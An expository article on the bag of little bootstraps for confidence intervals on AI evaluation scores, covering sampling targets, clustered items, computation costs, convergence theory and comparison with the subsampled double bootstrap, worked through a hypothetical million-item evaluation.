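# Bag of little bootstraps confidence intervals for AI evaluation scores on very large item sets

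## What a confidence interval for an evaluation score means

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks and grades each answer. Each graded question or task is an item, and the rule that turns the item scores into one reported number is the estimator. Usually the estimator is an average, the share of items the model got right. Sometimes it is more complex, like the method leaderboards use to fit ratings to thousands of head-to-head comparisons between models. A different set of items would have given a somewhat different number, and a confidence interval is the usual way to report how different.

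The bag of little bootstraps (BLB) is a method for computing confidence intervals on very large datasets. It is faster than the standard method, the bootstrap, because it works on a few small subsets of the data. Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues introduced it in *A Scalable Bootstrap for Massive Data* (2011) for cases where the bootstrap takes too long, and evaluations with hundreds of thousands or millions of items seem to fit that description. However, they set the method up for independent data points, and evaluation items often come in related groups.

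In a hypothetical evaluation, 500 authors each wrote 40 prompts, such as long documents or scenarios. Each prompt has 50 separately graded items, for a total of 1,000,000. A model answers every item once and gets 70% of them right.

### The score as an estimate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. A score of 70% is then an estimate of the model's average score over that population.

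If we created a new set of a million items many times and computed the score each time, the scores would scatter around the population average. Their distribution is the sampling distribution of the score, and its standard deviation is the standard error. This is impractical, but for an average of independent items, we can estimate the standard error from a single dataset by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, n. When items are either right or wrong and a share p of them are right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, it is √(0.21/1,000,000), or 0.046 percentage points. Miller's 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 69.91% to 70.09%.

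That is a very narrow interval, and it rests on the items being independent.

The "95%" describes the procedure, not the particular interval it produced. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced this idea in 1934. Over repeated draws of the data, a valid 95% procedure gives intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time. The share that actually do is called the coverage. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, some of them statisticians, and found misreadings in every group, including the belief that a computed interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that the 95% applies only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. If the million items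 are not independent, the procedure that gave an interval of 69.91% to 70.09% might capture the population average in far fewer than 95 of 100 repeats, and a reader could not tell this from the interval alone.

### Which true score?

Coverage needs a true value to cover, and evaluators can mean different things by it.

One possible target is the score on exactly these million items. Once the model has answered all of them, this target has no item-sampling error, because no other items are of interest. If the question is only how the model did on this set in this run, the answer is 70% and no interval is needed. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that the fixed set is the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing an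 item bank. A repeat would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not noise.

Another is the score on the wider population that the items represent, which is Miller's target. In its *New Report* on evaluation statistics (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". Its intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

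A confidence interval can also estimate a model's average score over all the runs it might have produced. A model run is one complete pass over the items with its own random seed and settings. Most models generate answers with some randomness, so a model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic-language models, ran each model three times per benchmark, changing only the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The variation was largest on a 100-question benchmark, where the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points.

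The variance of an item's score splits neatly along these lines. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise, which comes from drawing these questions and not others, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently; they add up to the total. How the 0.21 in the example divides depends on the model and the items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts per problem under each of two prompts. The scores of two attempts at the same problem had a median correlation of 0.744. If the same held in the example, about 0.156 of the 0.21 would come from differences between items and about 0.054 from chance in the answering. With independent items and answers, the standard error of that single 70% would be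 0.046 points as an estimate for the wider population and 0.023 points as an estimate of the model's average over repeated runs on these same items. As a statement of what this run scored on this set, it has no error at all. (The correlation comes from one coding benchmark at a low sampling temperature, so the 0.023 is only an illustration.)

Mixing up the two targets can make an interval wrong for both. Zhou and colleagues pooled each model's 99 × 5 = 495 answers as if they were independent, which is the analysis many people would try first. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set.

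Extra runs shrink only the prediction noise, so their benefit depends on how much of the total noise it makes up. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-education tasks with three runs each, attributes 85–92% of the variance to differences between tasks, so further runs would have reduced the noise only slightly. Extra runs can help more when two models are compared on the same questions, because much of the difference in difficulty cancels out, and Wang finds that prediction noise is typically the larger part of what remains.

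Methods that resample items, including BLB, imitate drawing items from a population. They therefore estimate uncertainty about the score on that wider population, and their intervals are too wide for an evaluator who cares only about the fixed set of items. The population is often a fiction, though. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that treating their own problems as a sample from a population is an idealisation, since the problems were simply the most recent ones available on a coding site. The 500 authors in the example were presumably whoever the evaluation's makers could hire. Still, most people who quote a benchmark score mean it as a claim about more than the items in the benchmark, so they need the wider interval.

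### Items that belong together

A cluster is a group of items whose scores may be correlated. Reading-comprehension evaluations contain many clusters. DROP, one of Miller's examples, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it. MGSM's 2,500 items are 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. In the running example, the 50 items on a prompt form a cluster, and so do the 2,000 items by one author, who may tend to write trick questions or make mistakes in the answer key.

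Groupings can be nested or crossed. Prompts are nested within authors when each prompt belongs to only one author, as in the example. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) likewise nests items within benchmarks. Two factors are crossed when every level of one appears with every level of the other. In Zhou and colleagues' crossed design, every model attempted every problem under both prompts, which produced 16 × 2 × 99 × 5 = 15,840 graded programs.

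Repeated runs can be nested or crossed, depending on what the repeats share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, describes a design in which every response is rated under every combination of prompt and model. The repeated calls are nested inside each combination because they are separate and independent. But if each run is a whole pass over the items with one seed and one set of settings, runs are crossed with prompts, because every run covers every prompt and anything odd about a run can affect all of its items at once.

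What "repeated draws of the data" means depends on how the items were produced. If 500 people wrote the million items, a new draw means 500 new people writing new prompts, not a million new items drawn independently. The figure of 0.046 points assumes independent draws. Positive correlation between scores on the same person's items makes the true standard error larger.

### The bootstrap, and what it costs

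Formulas for the standard error exist for averages and for some other estimators. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, works for a much wider range. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, lays out the procedure:

1. From the n items, draw n items at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. This is a resample.
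2. Compute the estimate on the resample, exactly as on the original data.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the resulting estimates as the standard error, or take the range of their middle 95% as a quick confidence interval.

The bootstrap resamples the observed data because nobody can draw more samples from the population, and the data are an estimate of that population. The resampled scores centre on the observed 70% and not on the unknown true score, so the bootstrap does not improve the estimate and only indicates how far off it might be. Hesterberg adds that resampling should follow the way the data were originally drawn, which becomes important when the data contain clusters.

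Resampling an evaluation reuses the existing grades, so the model doesn't have to answer any items again. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for a suite of image tasks. They resampled the test items within each task, recomputed each task's accuracy, averaged over tasks, and used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled averages as the ends of the interval. They held the trained models fixed, so their intervals don't include variation from retraining the models.

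A resample contains about 63% of the distinct items. A single draw misses a given item with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which for large n is close to 1/e, or 0.368. The item therefore appears at least once with probability of about 0.632. In the example, each resample contains roughly 632,000 distinct items, so recomputing the score takes nearly as much work as computing it the first time.

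How long the bootstrap takes depends on the estimator. Averaging a million stored grades takes almost no time, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary there because the formula is enough unless the estimator or the sampling scheme is complicated. Fitting a model can take much longer. *On statistics, computation and scalability* (Jordan, 2013) reports a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) with 6,000,000 data points and 3,000 input variables, where each resample took about 2,000 seconds on 80 processor cores. Efron's old advice was to use 200 resamples for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval, which at that speed would take between four and five days and 23 days, respectively. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people with the same data do not get noticeably different answers, and this would take over seven months. The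 hardware is more than a decade old and the same job would run faster now, but it would still need hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as one fit.

One way to reduce the computation is to resample fewer items. Subsampling recomputes the estimate on many smaller samples of size b drawn without replacement, and the m-out-of-n bootstrap does the same with replacement (m is the usual letter for what is here b). Statisticians developed both methods in the 1990s for estimators on which the ordinary bootstrap fails, and the saving in computation was a side benefit. Estimates from smaller samples vary too much, so their spread has to be rescaled. With b = 10,000 independent items from the example, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.46 points, which has to be multiplied by √(b/n) = 1/10 to get the correct 0.046. That factor is correct for averages and other estimators whose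 error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but some estimators need a different one. Dalitz and Lögler (2024), who wrote the *moonboot* software for these methods, advise users to supply the correct rate because estimating it from the data is unreliable. It is also hard to choose b, because, as Jordan explains, a small b makes every estimate noisy and a large b leaves too few separate samples, and a good value in between is hard to find.

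BLB keeps the small subsets but weights each one up to the full n, so it doesn't need the rescaling. It is worth using for an evaluation like the one with 500 authors if its interval would contain the population score in about 95% of repeated draws, even when the items come in clusters, and if it takes less computation than the alternatives. For a plain average, those alternatives include a formula that needs one pass over the data.

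## How the bag of little bootstraps works

BLB runs a bootstrap inside each of several small subsets of the data, with one change. Every resample consists of n draws, as many as there are items in the full dataset, even though the subset holds only b items. The user supplies an estimator and a quality measure, which is whatever number should describe the uncertainty, such as a standard error or the two ends of a confidence interval. The user also sets the number of subsets, s, and the number of resamples per subset, r. The algorithm of Kleiner and colleagues then goes as follows:

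1. Pick b distinct items at random from the n items. (Or shuffle the data once, cut it into separate blocks of b items, and take one block.)
2. Draw n times with replacement from these b items, and record only how often each item came up.
3. Compute the estimate on the b items, with the counts as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are r estimates, and compute the quality measure from them.
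5. Do all of this for s subsets, and average the s quality measures.

The counts in step 2 follow a multinomial distribution with n trials and b equally likely cells, the same distribution as the tallies from rolling a fair b-sided die n times. Software can generate the counts without simulating each roll. They add up to n, the number of draws the resample represents, which is called its nominal size. The resample contains at most b distinct items.

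### Twelve items by hand

Suppose an evaluation has n = 12 items and a model gets eight of them right. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.667 × 0.333/12) = 0.136. With b = 4, the first subset might contain three right answers and one wrong one. Twelve rolls of a four-sided die might then give these counts:

| Item in the subset | Score | Count | Score × count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
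| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | 8 |

The weighted score is 8/12 = 0.667, against 0.75 for the subset itself. Another twelve rolls would give other counts and usually another score.

In this small case we can calculate the spread of those scores exactly. Only item C is wrong, so the weighted score is 1 minus C's count divided by 12. C's count is binomial, with 12 trials and a probability of 1/4, so its variance is 12 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 2.25. Dividing by 12² gives the weighted score a variance of 0.0156, and so a standard deviation of 0.125. The familiar formula gives the same number with the subset's share of right answers: √(0.75 × 0.25/12) = 0.125.

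If the remaining eight items form two more subsets, with three and two right answers, their standard errors are 0.125 and 0.144. The average over the three subsets is 0.131, which is close to 0.136. This is partly luck, because a subset with four right answers would have produced a weighted score of 1 every time and a standard error of zero. In *Optimal Subsampling Bootstrap for Massive Data*, Ma, Leng and Wang (2023) show that, in general, the weighted means from a subset centre on the subset's own mean, and their variance is the subset's variance divided by n. On average, this variance is 1 − 1/b times the correct variance, which is only three-quarters of it when b = 4 but above 99.9% when b is in the thousands.

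### Why the result needs no rescaling

Drawing twelve times from the four items gives a standard deviation of 0.125 directly. Drawing only four times would give 0.217, which is the standard deviation for an evaluation with four items, and we would have to multiply it by √(4/12) to get 0.125.

Four items can stand in for twelve because, as Jordan explains, a random subset of the data is itself a random sample from the population, so it roughly approximates the population. We can draw from the subset as many times as we like, and drawing n times imitates an evaluation of the size we have.

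In an ordinary bootstrap resample, the number of times an item is drawn averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 1. With a million draws from 3,981 items, the average is 251 and the standard deviation is about 16. Every item is almost certain to be present, and its weight varies by only about 6%. The estimates therefore vary little from one resample to the next, as they should for a score based on a million items.

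This works only if the number of draws is n. The R function *drBLB*, described on its RDocumentation page, takes n as a separate argument because it receives only one subset at a time. An analyst who entered the subset size b instead of n would get intervals too wide by a factor of √(n/b), or about 16 in the million-item example.

### Why the estimator must accept weights

A resample of nominal size n takes little compute only if the estimator can accept four copies of item C as a single entry with a weight of four. If it needs four separate copies, the resample again has n rows and saves no compute. RDocumentation therefore limits *drBLB* to methods with a weights option.

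Many common estimators accept weighted items. Averages are the simplest case. *The Big Data Bootstrap* (Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2012), a shorter conference paper on the same method, lists linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines (a type of classifier). These are M-estimators, which find the parameters that minimise a sum of one loss term per item, so a weight multiplies the item's term. Leaderboard ratings usually come from a form of logistic regression on head-to-head comparisons, so they accept weights too.

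Some estimators are slow even on b items. In *Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Kernel-Based Estimators in Large-Scale Causal Inference*, Kosko, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues (2026) fit theirs only once per subset. They save each item's contribution to the result and, for each resample, take a weighted average of the saved contributions. This is faster than the original algorithm, but it assumes that refitting on each resample would make little difference.

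Jordan mentions that the weights can also be drawn from a Poisson distribution, separately for each item. The weights then add up to roughly n instead of exactly n, so a weighted mean has to divide by their actual total. Dividing by n would add the variation in the total to the variation in the score. For a model with 70% accuracy, this would raise the standard error from 0.046 to 0.084 percentage points.

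### A million answers, treated as independent

For the evaluation with 1,000,000 graded answers and 70% accuracy, setting b = n^0.6 gives 3,981 items per subset. With s = 10 and r = 100, the method computes 1,000 weighted scores in total. We ignore for now that 500 authors wrote the items.

Suppose the first subset has 2,787 right answers, or 70.01%. In each resample, the number of draws that land on a right answer is binomial with a million trials, a mean of about 700,075 and a standard deviation of 458. Dividing by a million gives weighted scores with a mean of 70.01% and a standard deviation of 0.0458 points. The usual standard error formula gives the same figure for the full dataset.

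Another subset might be harder, with 2,758 right answers, or 69.28%. Its weighted scores centre on that lower figure, but their standard deviation is 0.0461 points, almost the same as before. The standard deviations are close because p(1 − p) changes slowly with p, and a few thousand items are enough to estimate it well.

Most of the noise comes from the limited number of resamples. A standard deviation calculated from 100 values is typically off by about 7%, and averaging over ten subsets reduces the error to about 2%. A BLB run would therefore usually give a standard error between 0.045 and 0.047 points.

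So BLB gives the same answer as the formula but takes much more computation. Like the formula, it assumes that items are independent. Steps 1 and 2 pick items one at a time without regard to who wrote them, so the resulting weights don't reflect any tendency for an author's items to succeed or fail together.

### Why it averages the uncertainty and not the scores

Each subset produces weighted scores and a quality measure. Pooling all 1,000 weighted scores and taking their standard deviation would give a value roughly sixteen times too large, because the subsets differ from one another much more than the resamples within a subset do. A score based on 3,981 items has a standard error of 0.73 points, so the pooled standard deviation would be about 0.7 points. Sengupta, Volgushev and Shao (2015), in *A subsampled double bootstrap for massive data*, avoid this problem by writing BLB in a form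 that subtracts the subset's own estimate from each resampled estimate before measuring the spread.

Averaging the ten subset scores into a new overall score is not a good idea either. Together the subsets contain at most 39,810 items, about 4% of the data, so the average has a standard error of about 0.23 points. The score on the full dataset is five times as precise, and we already have it. Kleiner and colleagues' algorithm returns only the averaged quality measure, but the review *Statistical Methods and Computing for Big Data* (2015) describes BLB as combining the estimates as well. A reader who follows that description with only a few subsets would report a less precise score than the one from the full dataset.

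The way the confidence interval is computed can cause the same problem. In their experiments, Kleiner and colleagues take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the weighted estimates in each subset, then average the lower ends and the upper ends across subsets. The resulting interval has about the right width, but it is centred on the average of the subset estimates. Kosko and colleagues use the same kind of interval, and their proof that it is valid requires the subsets to cover nearly all of the data. Their own subsets meet this requirement. In one analysis of 2,980,739 births, they used 2,500 separate subsets of 1,192 births each, which leaves out only 739.

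Ten subsets of the million answers fall far short of that. The averaged interval would have the correct width, about 0.18 points, but its centre would typically be off by 0.23 points. Even with independent items, it would contain the true score only about 30% of the time. Kleiner and colleagues judged their intervals by width, so their experiments would not have revealed this error.

There are two easy ways to fix it. The analyst can use enough separate subsets to cover the data, about 251 here, or keep ten subsets, average their standard errors, and put the interval around the full-data score of 70%. With percentiles, the second option is to subtract each subset's own score from its percentiles, average the differences across subsets, and add the averages to 70%. The second option takes much less computation when the full-data score is already available.

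Averaging over subsets is still useful for the quality measure itself. A single subset approximates the population less well than the full dataset does, but averaging partly cancels the subsets' errors. Kleiner and colleagues note that medians could replace the averages.

### Storage and the size of the subsets

The method was developed for datasets that don't fit on one machine. Kleiner and colleagues give an example with a million data points of 1 MB each. The full dataset takes up 1 TB, and an ordinary bootstrap resample, with about 632,000 distinct points, takes up about 632 GB. A BLB subset with b = n^0.6 needs at most 4 GB, and all its resamples can share that 4 GB because only the weights change. One pass over the data is enough to create the subsets, which can then go to different machines. A single computer can also process them one after another, and may then be able to assess the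 uncertainty of an estimate it could not compute on the full data.

Evaluation data are often much smaller. A million right-or-wrong grades fit in about 1 MB, so storage isn't a problem for an average score. The savings matter more for an estimator that needs long transcripts or many variables per item. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a tool that spreads evaluations of up to millions of examples over many machines. The tool uses the ordinary bootstrap, for instance with 1,000 resamples, and Mitra notes that the computation grows with the size of the dataset. BLB could replace that step, although the tool also offers plain formulas for averages and proportions.

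Based on their experiments, Kleiner and colleagues suggest that a subset size of b = n^0.7 is reasonable in many situations. For a million items, that is 15,849, about four times the subset size in the example above. They have no way to choose b automatically without much extra computation, because the computations for one value of b are of little use for another. Kosko and colleagues prefer to choose b by weighing how many data points the estimator needs to work properly against the computing time.

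That question matters for evaluations that measure rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous on 100 of the million items, and the score is the failure rate. About two-thirds of subsets with 3,981 items would contain no failures at all, and each of these would report a standard error of zero. The average over many subsets would come to about 56% of the correct standard error. With 15,849 items per subset it would be about 86%, which is still too low. (For this estimator, averaging the variances and taking the square root at the end removes nearly all of the error.)

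### When to stop

The user can run the computation until the results stabilize instead of fixing r and s in advance. Kleiner and colleagues propose a stopping rule with two settings, a tolerance ε and a window w. After each new resample, the program recalculates the quality measure and compares it with each of the previous w values. If all of them are within a relative distance ε of the current value, the program stops resampling that subset and moves on to the next. When the quality measure consists of several numbers, such as one interval width per regression coefficient, the rule uses the average of their relative differences.

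The same rule, applied to the running average over subsets, determines when there are enough subsets. Kleiner and colleagues use ε = 0.05 in both cases, with w = 20 for resamples and w = 3 for subsets. In one of their tests, a logistic regression on simulated data, the rule stopped after 50 to 150 resamples per subset for confidence intervals (mean 89.6) and 40 to 110 for standard errors (mean 67.7). Confidence intervals probably needed more resamples because percentiles far out in a distribution are harder to estimate than its standard deviation.

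The 5% threshold applies only to recent changes in the estimated standard error, so the remaining error can be larger. After 100 resamples, a subset's estimate is still typically off by about 7%, even though it may have changed by less than 5% over the last 20. The rule also can't detect an error that all the subsets share, such as the error caused by treating related items as independent.

For an evaluation score, the stopping rule should track the interval's width or the standard error rather than the ends of the interval. The ends of an interval around 70% could each move by more than three points and still be within 5% of their previous values, so a program that tracked them would stop almost as soon as it had enough values to compare.

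Sengupta and colleagues object that users with limited computing time have no good basis for choosing ε, because they cannot know in advance how variable the quality measure will be. They propose drawing a single resample from each of many subsets, so that the user can keep adding subsets until the time runs out.

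## Independent items: what the theory guarantees

Kleiner and colleagues prove that BLB converges to the right answer, and that it can do so as fast as the ordinary bootstrap, if the items are independent draws from one population. For now we treat the million answers that way, although 500 authors wrote the items in groups. When the estimator is an average, the best way to divide computing time between subsets and resamples is also known fairly exactly.

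### Consistency

Write ξ for the true value of the quality measure, for example the width of the interval we would get if we could redraw the whole dataset as often as we liked. Write ξⱼ for the value that BLB gets from subset j with an unlimited number of resamples. The consistency theorem is then

(ξ₁ + … + ξₛ)/s − ξ → 0 in probability, as b → ∞ and n → ∞.

For any margin of error, however small, the chance that BLB's estimate differs from the true value by more than that margin goes to zero as the dataset size n and the subset size b grow. The number of subsets can stay fixed, even at one, and b can grow far more slowly than n.

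The standard error goes to zero as n grows, so a program that always printed zero would pass a careless version of this test. The theorem therefore uses √n × (estimate − true value), whose spread approaches a fixed number. For the score of 70%, that number is √0.21, or 0.458.

The estimator must also be smooth (technically, Hadamard differentiable), meaning that a small change in the distribution of the data changes the estimate by a roughly proportional amount. Averages qualify, and so, under some regularity conditions, do the M-estimators behind regressions and leaderboard ratings. In addition, the quality measure must vary continuously with the distribution of the scaled error. Probabilities meet this condition directly. Kleiner and colleagues note that more general measures seem to need stronger assumptions. The standard error is one such measure, because a few rare, enormous estimates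 can distort it, though an average of scores between 0 and 1 can't produce such estimates.

The scaled error is a distance from a centre, so the theorem covers the width of an interval and the distance from the estimate to each end. It doesn't cover the position of an interval made by averaging raw percentiles over a few subsets, which was the problem in the earlier example with ten subsets.

The proof uses independence twice. First, a central limit theorem for independent draws gives the limiting distribution of the real score's scaled error. Second, a random subset of b independent items has exactly the same distribution as b fresh draws from the population. An existing bootstrap theorem then shows that, for n draws from the subset, the scaled difference between their score and the subset's own score has the same limiting distribution. If a model tends to get items by the same author right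 or wrong together, the real score varies more than this central limit theorem implies. BLB still draws items one at a time, so it converges to the smaller spread, and collecting more data would not correct this.

### How fast the error shrinks

Consistency alone doesn't tell us whether a million items are enough. Kleiner and colleagues' other theorems deal with speed, and they start from a series that statisticians have long used to study the bootstrap:

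ξ = z + p₁/√n + p₂/n + …

Suppose ξ is the 97.5th percentile of the estimate's error divided by its estimated standard error. Then z is 1.96 for every dataset, and p₁ and p₂ depend on features of the population such as its skewness. A formula based on the normal distribution uses only the 1.96, so its error is of order 1/√n. The bootstrap also estimates p₁ from the data, which reduces the error to order 1/n.

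BLB estimates p₁ and p₂ from only b items, so its version of them is rougher. But the series still has √n in the denominators, because each resample has nominal size n, and this scales down the roughness. For subsets drawn at random, possibly with items in common, the total error is at most of order

√(v/(ns)) + 1/n + 1/(b√n),

where v is the variance of the estimated coefficients from one subset to another. The last term comes from the bias of a small subset. It is no larger than 1/n if b is at least of order √n, which is 1,000 in the example, and 3,981 is comfortably above that. The term with v is no larger than 1/n if s is at least of order nv. With both conditions met, BLB has the same order of accuracy as the bootstrap.

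If the subsets are disjoint, meaning they have no items in common, the error is of order 1/√(nbs) + 1/(b√n), and s of order n/b is enough, which means using all the data once. In the example that is 251 subsets. For overlapping subsets, the general bound that Kleiner and colleagues give for v leads to an s of order √n + n/b, or about 1,250. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so neither is a recommended setting. The bounds differ because disjoint subsets of independent items are independent of each other, so averaging over s of them divides the variance by s. Overlapping subsets are independent only once we take the dataset as given, so the proof adds a separate term for the dataset's deviation from the population.

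These proofs also use independence between items at a lower level. They require the variance of a subset's average to fall as 1/b and the expected product of two items' scores to equal the product of their expectations. Both conditions can fail when two items have the same author.

The faster rate matters very little for an evaluation score at this size. With a million right-or-wrong answers and 70% accuracy, the correction for skewness moves the 97.5th percentile from 1.960 to about 1.961. The series also doesn't strictly hold for right-or-wrong scores, because the number of right answers changes in whole steps, which adds another error of order 1/√n. The faster rate also depends on dividing by an estimated standard error. Plain percentile intervals don't do this, so both BLB and the bootstrap generally lose a factor of √n in their convergence rate when they use them.

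The theorems also assume unlimited resamples, as is usual in this kind of analysis, so they leave out the noise from resampling. With r = 100, that noise is much larger than all these terms.

### The error for an average score

Ma and colleagues include that noise. They work out how accurately BLB estimates the variance of an average, meaning the square of its standard error, when b, s and r are all finite. The true variance for independent items is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single score. As mentioned earlier, BLB's estimate is on average 1 − 1/b times this, which is only 0.025% too low with b = 3,981. What matters is how much the estimate varies from one run of the whole procedure to the next. The ordinary formula has some variation too, because it has to estimate σ² from the data. Its estimate of σ²/n has variance (σ₄ − σ⁴)/n³, where σ₄ is the fourth central moment, the average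 fourth power of a score's distance from the mean. For BLB, this variance is larger by a factor of

1 + n/(bs) + c·n/(sr), with c = 2σ⁴/(σ₄ − σ⁴).

Ma and Wang (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Subsampling Bootstraps*, had already derived the same expression, and the steps are short. Within a subset, each resample contributes one squared deviation from the subset's score. These squared deviations are independent once the subset is fixed, and each is a very noisy estimate of the subset's variance divided by n. Averaging s × r of them leaves the term with c. The subsets' own variances differ from that of the full dataset, which leaves n/(bs), and the full dataset differs from the population, which leaves the 1. (If the subsets are disjoint, the 1 drops out, because the variation between subsets already includes it.)

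For right-or-wrong scores at 70% accuracy, σ² is 0.21 and σ⁴ is 0.0441. The fourth central moment is 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.0777, so c = 0.0882/0.0336 = 2.625. With n = 1,000,000, b = 3,981, s = 10 and r = 100, the terms are as follows.

| Source of error | Term | Typical error in the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The million items are a sample | 1 | 0.04% |
| The subsets contain at most 39,810 items | n/(bs) = 25 | 0.22% |
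| There are only 1,000 resamples | c·n/(sr) = 2,625 | 2.24% |
| Total | 2,651 | 2.25% |

Each percentage in the last column is the square root of that term's variance, divided by σ²/n and then halved. The halving is needed because a small percentage error in a variance is half as large in its square root.

BLB's estimate of the variance therefore has about 2,650 times the variance of the formula's. The formula's typical error here is 0.04%, so BLB's, though about 50 times larger, is still only about 2%. BLB's 95% interval around the full-data score would usually match the formula's to two decimals. An estimate 2.25% too small would lower the coverage from 95% to about 94.5%, and averaged over many runs the loss is around 0.02 percentage points.

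The inflation factor c can also mislead in the other direction. At 50% accuracy, σ₄ equals σ⁴ and c is infinite because the formula's leading error vanishes where p(1 − p) is flat, at its peak. BLB's typical error is still about 2.2%. As a share of the variance, the error due to resampling is √(2/(sr)), which depends only on the number of resamples and not on the scores, so it is more useful to remember than c.

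Ma and colleagues derive their result by assuming that b, s and r all grow at the same rate, and using ten subsets hardly fits that assumption. However, the steps above don't need many subsets when the estimator is an average. In simulations with s and r of 25 and 50, their formula also came within 9% of the observed error.

The same percentages apply to other smooth functions of averages. If the reported number is g(average), its standard error is approximately the standard error of the average multiplied by the slope of g, and the slope changes the true standard error and BLB's estimate of it by the same factor. The result also extends to functions of several averages, which covers correlations and linear regression, and to a version of logistic regression that takes one step from a preliminary estimate, though the constants change with the estimator. Ma and colleagues leave quantile regression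 as an open problem because its loss function isn't smooth.

These errors are relative to σ²/n, which is the true variance only for independent items. For items in groups, the 2.25% would be BLB's error in estimating σ²/n rather than in estimating the true variance.

### Matching the formula isn't worth it

BLB matches the formula's precision up to a constant only if b is at least of order √n and both bs and sr are at least of order n. With b = s = r = 1,000, the typical error in the standard error would fall from about 2% to about 0.1%. The program would have to process a billion weighted items instead of four million, and the interval would still be the same to two decimals.

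The ordinary bootstrap has the same problem. To match the formula, it needs on the order of n resamples, here about a million, yet people use 1,000 or 10,000 without trouble. With 1,000 resamples, its inflation factor is 2,626, compared with 2,651 for BLB. For this score, bootstrapping ten small subsets containing only 4% of the items is therefore almost as accurate as taking 1,000 resamples of the full million. An analyst who wants more accuracy from BLB should add resamples first. Four times as many would halve the error to about 1.1%.

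Whether to get the extra resamples from the same subsets or from new ones depends on their cost. Suppose that bringing an item into a subset takes time α₂ and that using it in one resample takes time α₁. Ma and colleagues show that for a given b, the most accurate use of a fixed amount of time is to set

r = √(c·b·α₂/α₁)

and spend whatever time remains on further subsets. If the two costs are equal, this gives r = 102 in the example, so r = 100 is nearly ideal. If the subsets have to come from a slow disk, it makes sense to get more out of each one. In a test where Ma and Wang's program read its subsets from disk, with b = 5,000, the rule gave r = 1,515. The user can estimate α₁ and α₂ from a few short trial runs.

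This answers the question Sengupta and colleagues raised about BLB, at least for estimators that behave like averages. But the rule requires b to be chosen first, and Ma and colleagues use b = n^0.7, which did well in their simulations.

### The subsampled double bootstrap

Sengupta and colleagues' own solution was to remove the choice of r. Their subsampled double bootstrap repeats the following steps:

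1. Draw a random subset of b items and compute the estimate on it.
2. Draw one resample of nominal size n from the subset and compute the weighted estimate.
3. Record the difference between the two estimates.

Each of the s subsets gives one difference. The spread of these differences gives the standard error, and their percentiles, suitably placed around the full-data score, give a confidence interval. Sengupta and colleagues prove that the method is consistent for independent items under essentially the same smoothness conditions as BLB. They needed a different proof because BLB resamples each subset many times, while this method draws a new subset for every resample.

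Let t(b) be the time it takes to compute the estimate on b distinct items. BLB computes it once on each subset and once on each resample, so it takes

s(r + 1) × t(b).

The subsampled double bootstrap takes

2s × t(b).

With s = 10 and r = 100, BLB takes 1,010 × t(b). In the same time, the subsampled double bootstrap can process 505 subsets. In the million-item example, those subsets would include about 87% of the items at least once, compared with 4% for BLB.

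For an ordinary accuracy score, using more of the data is not an advantage, although Sengupta and colleagues present it as one. Only 505 of the 1,010 computations produce a resample, and Ma and colleagues' formula for this method, 1 + c·n/s, gives a typical error of about 3.1% in the standard error, against 2.2% for BLB. The table shows that using few items is not BLB's main source of error, so using more gains little. The formulas for the amount of computation also leave out the time for drawing the subsets, and reading 505 subsets from a disk takes about fifty times as long as reading ten.

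The comparison reverses for rare events, as in the evaluation where a model does something dangerous on 100 of the million items. Ten subsets of 3,981 items contain about four of those failures in total, so a variance estimate based on them will typically be off by about 50%. The 505 subsets contain about 87 of the failures, so their estimate would typically be off by about 17%, compared with 10% for the formula applied to the full dataset. BLB therefore makes better use of the time if a few thousand items represent the population well enough, but the other method is better when a handful of items determines the result, because it includes more of them.

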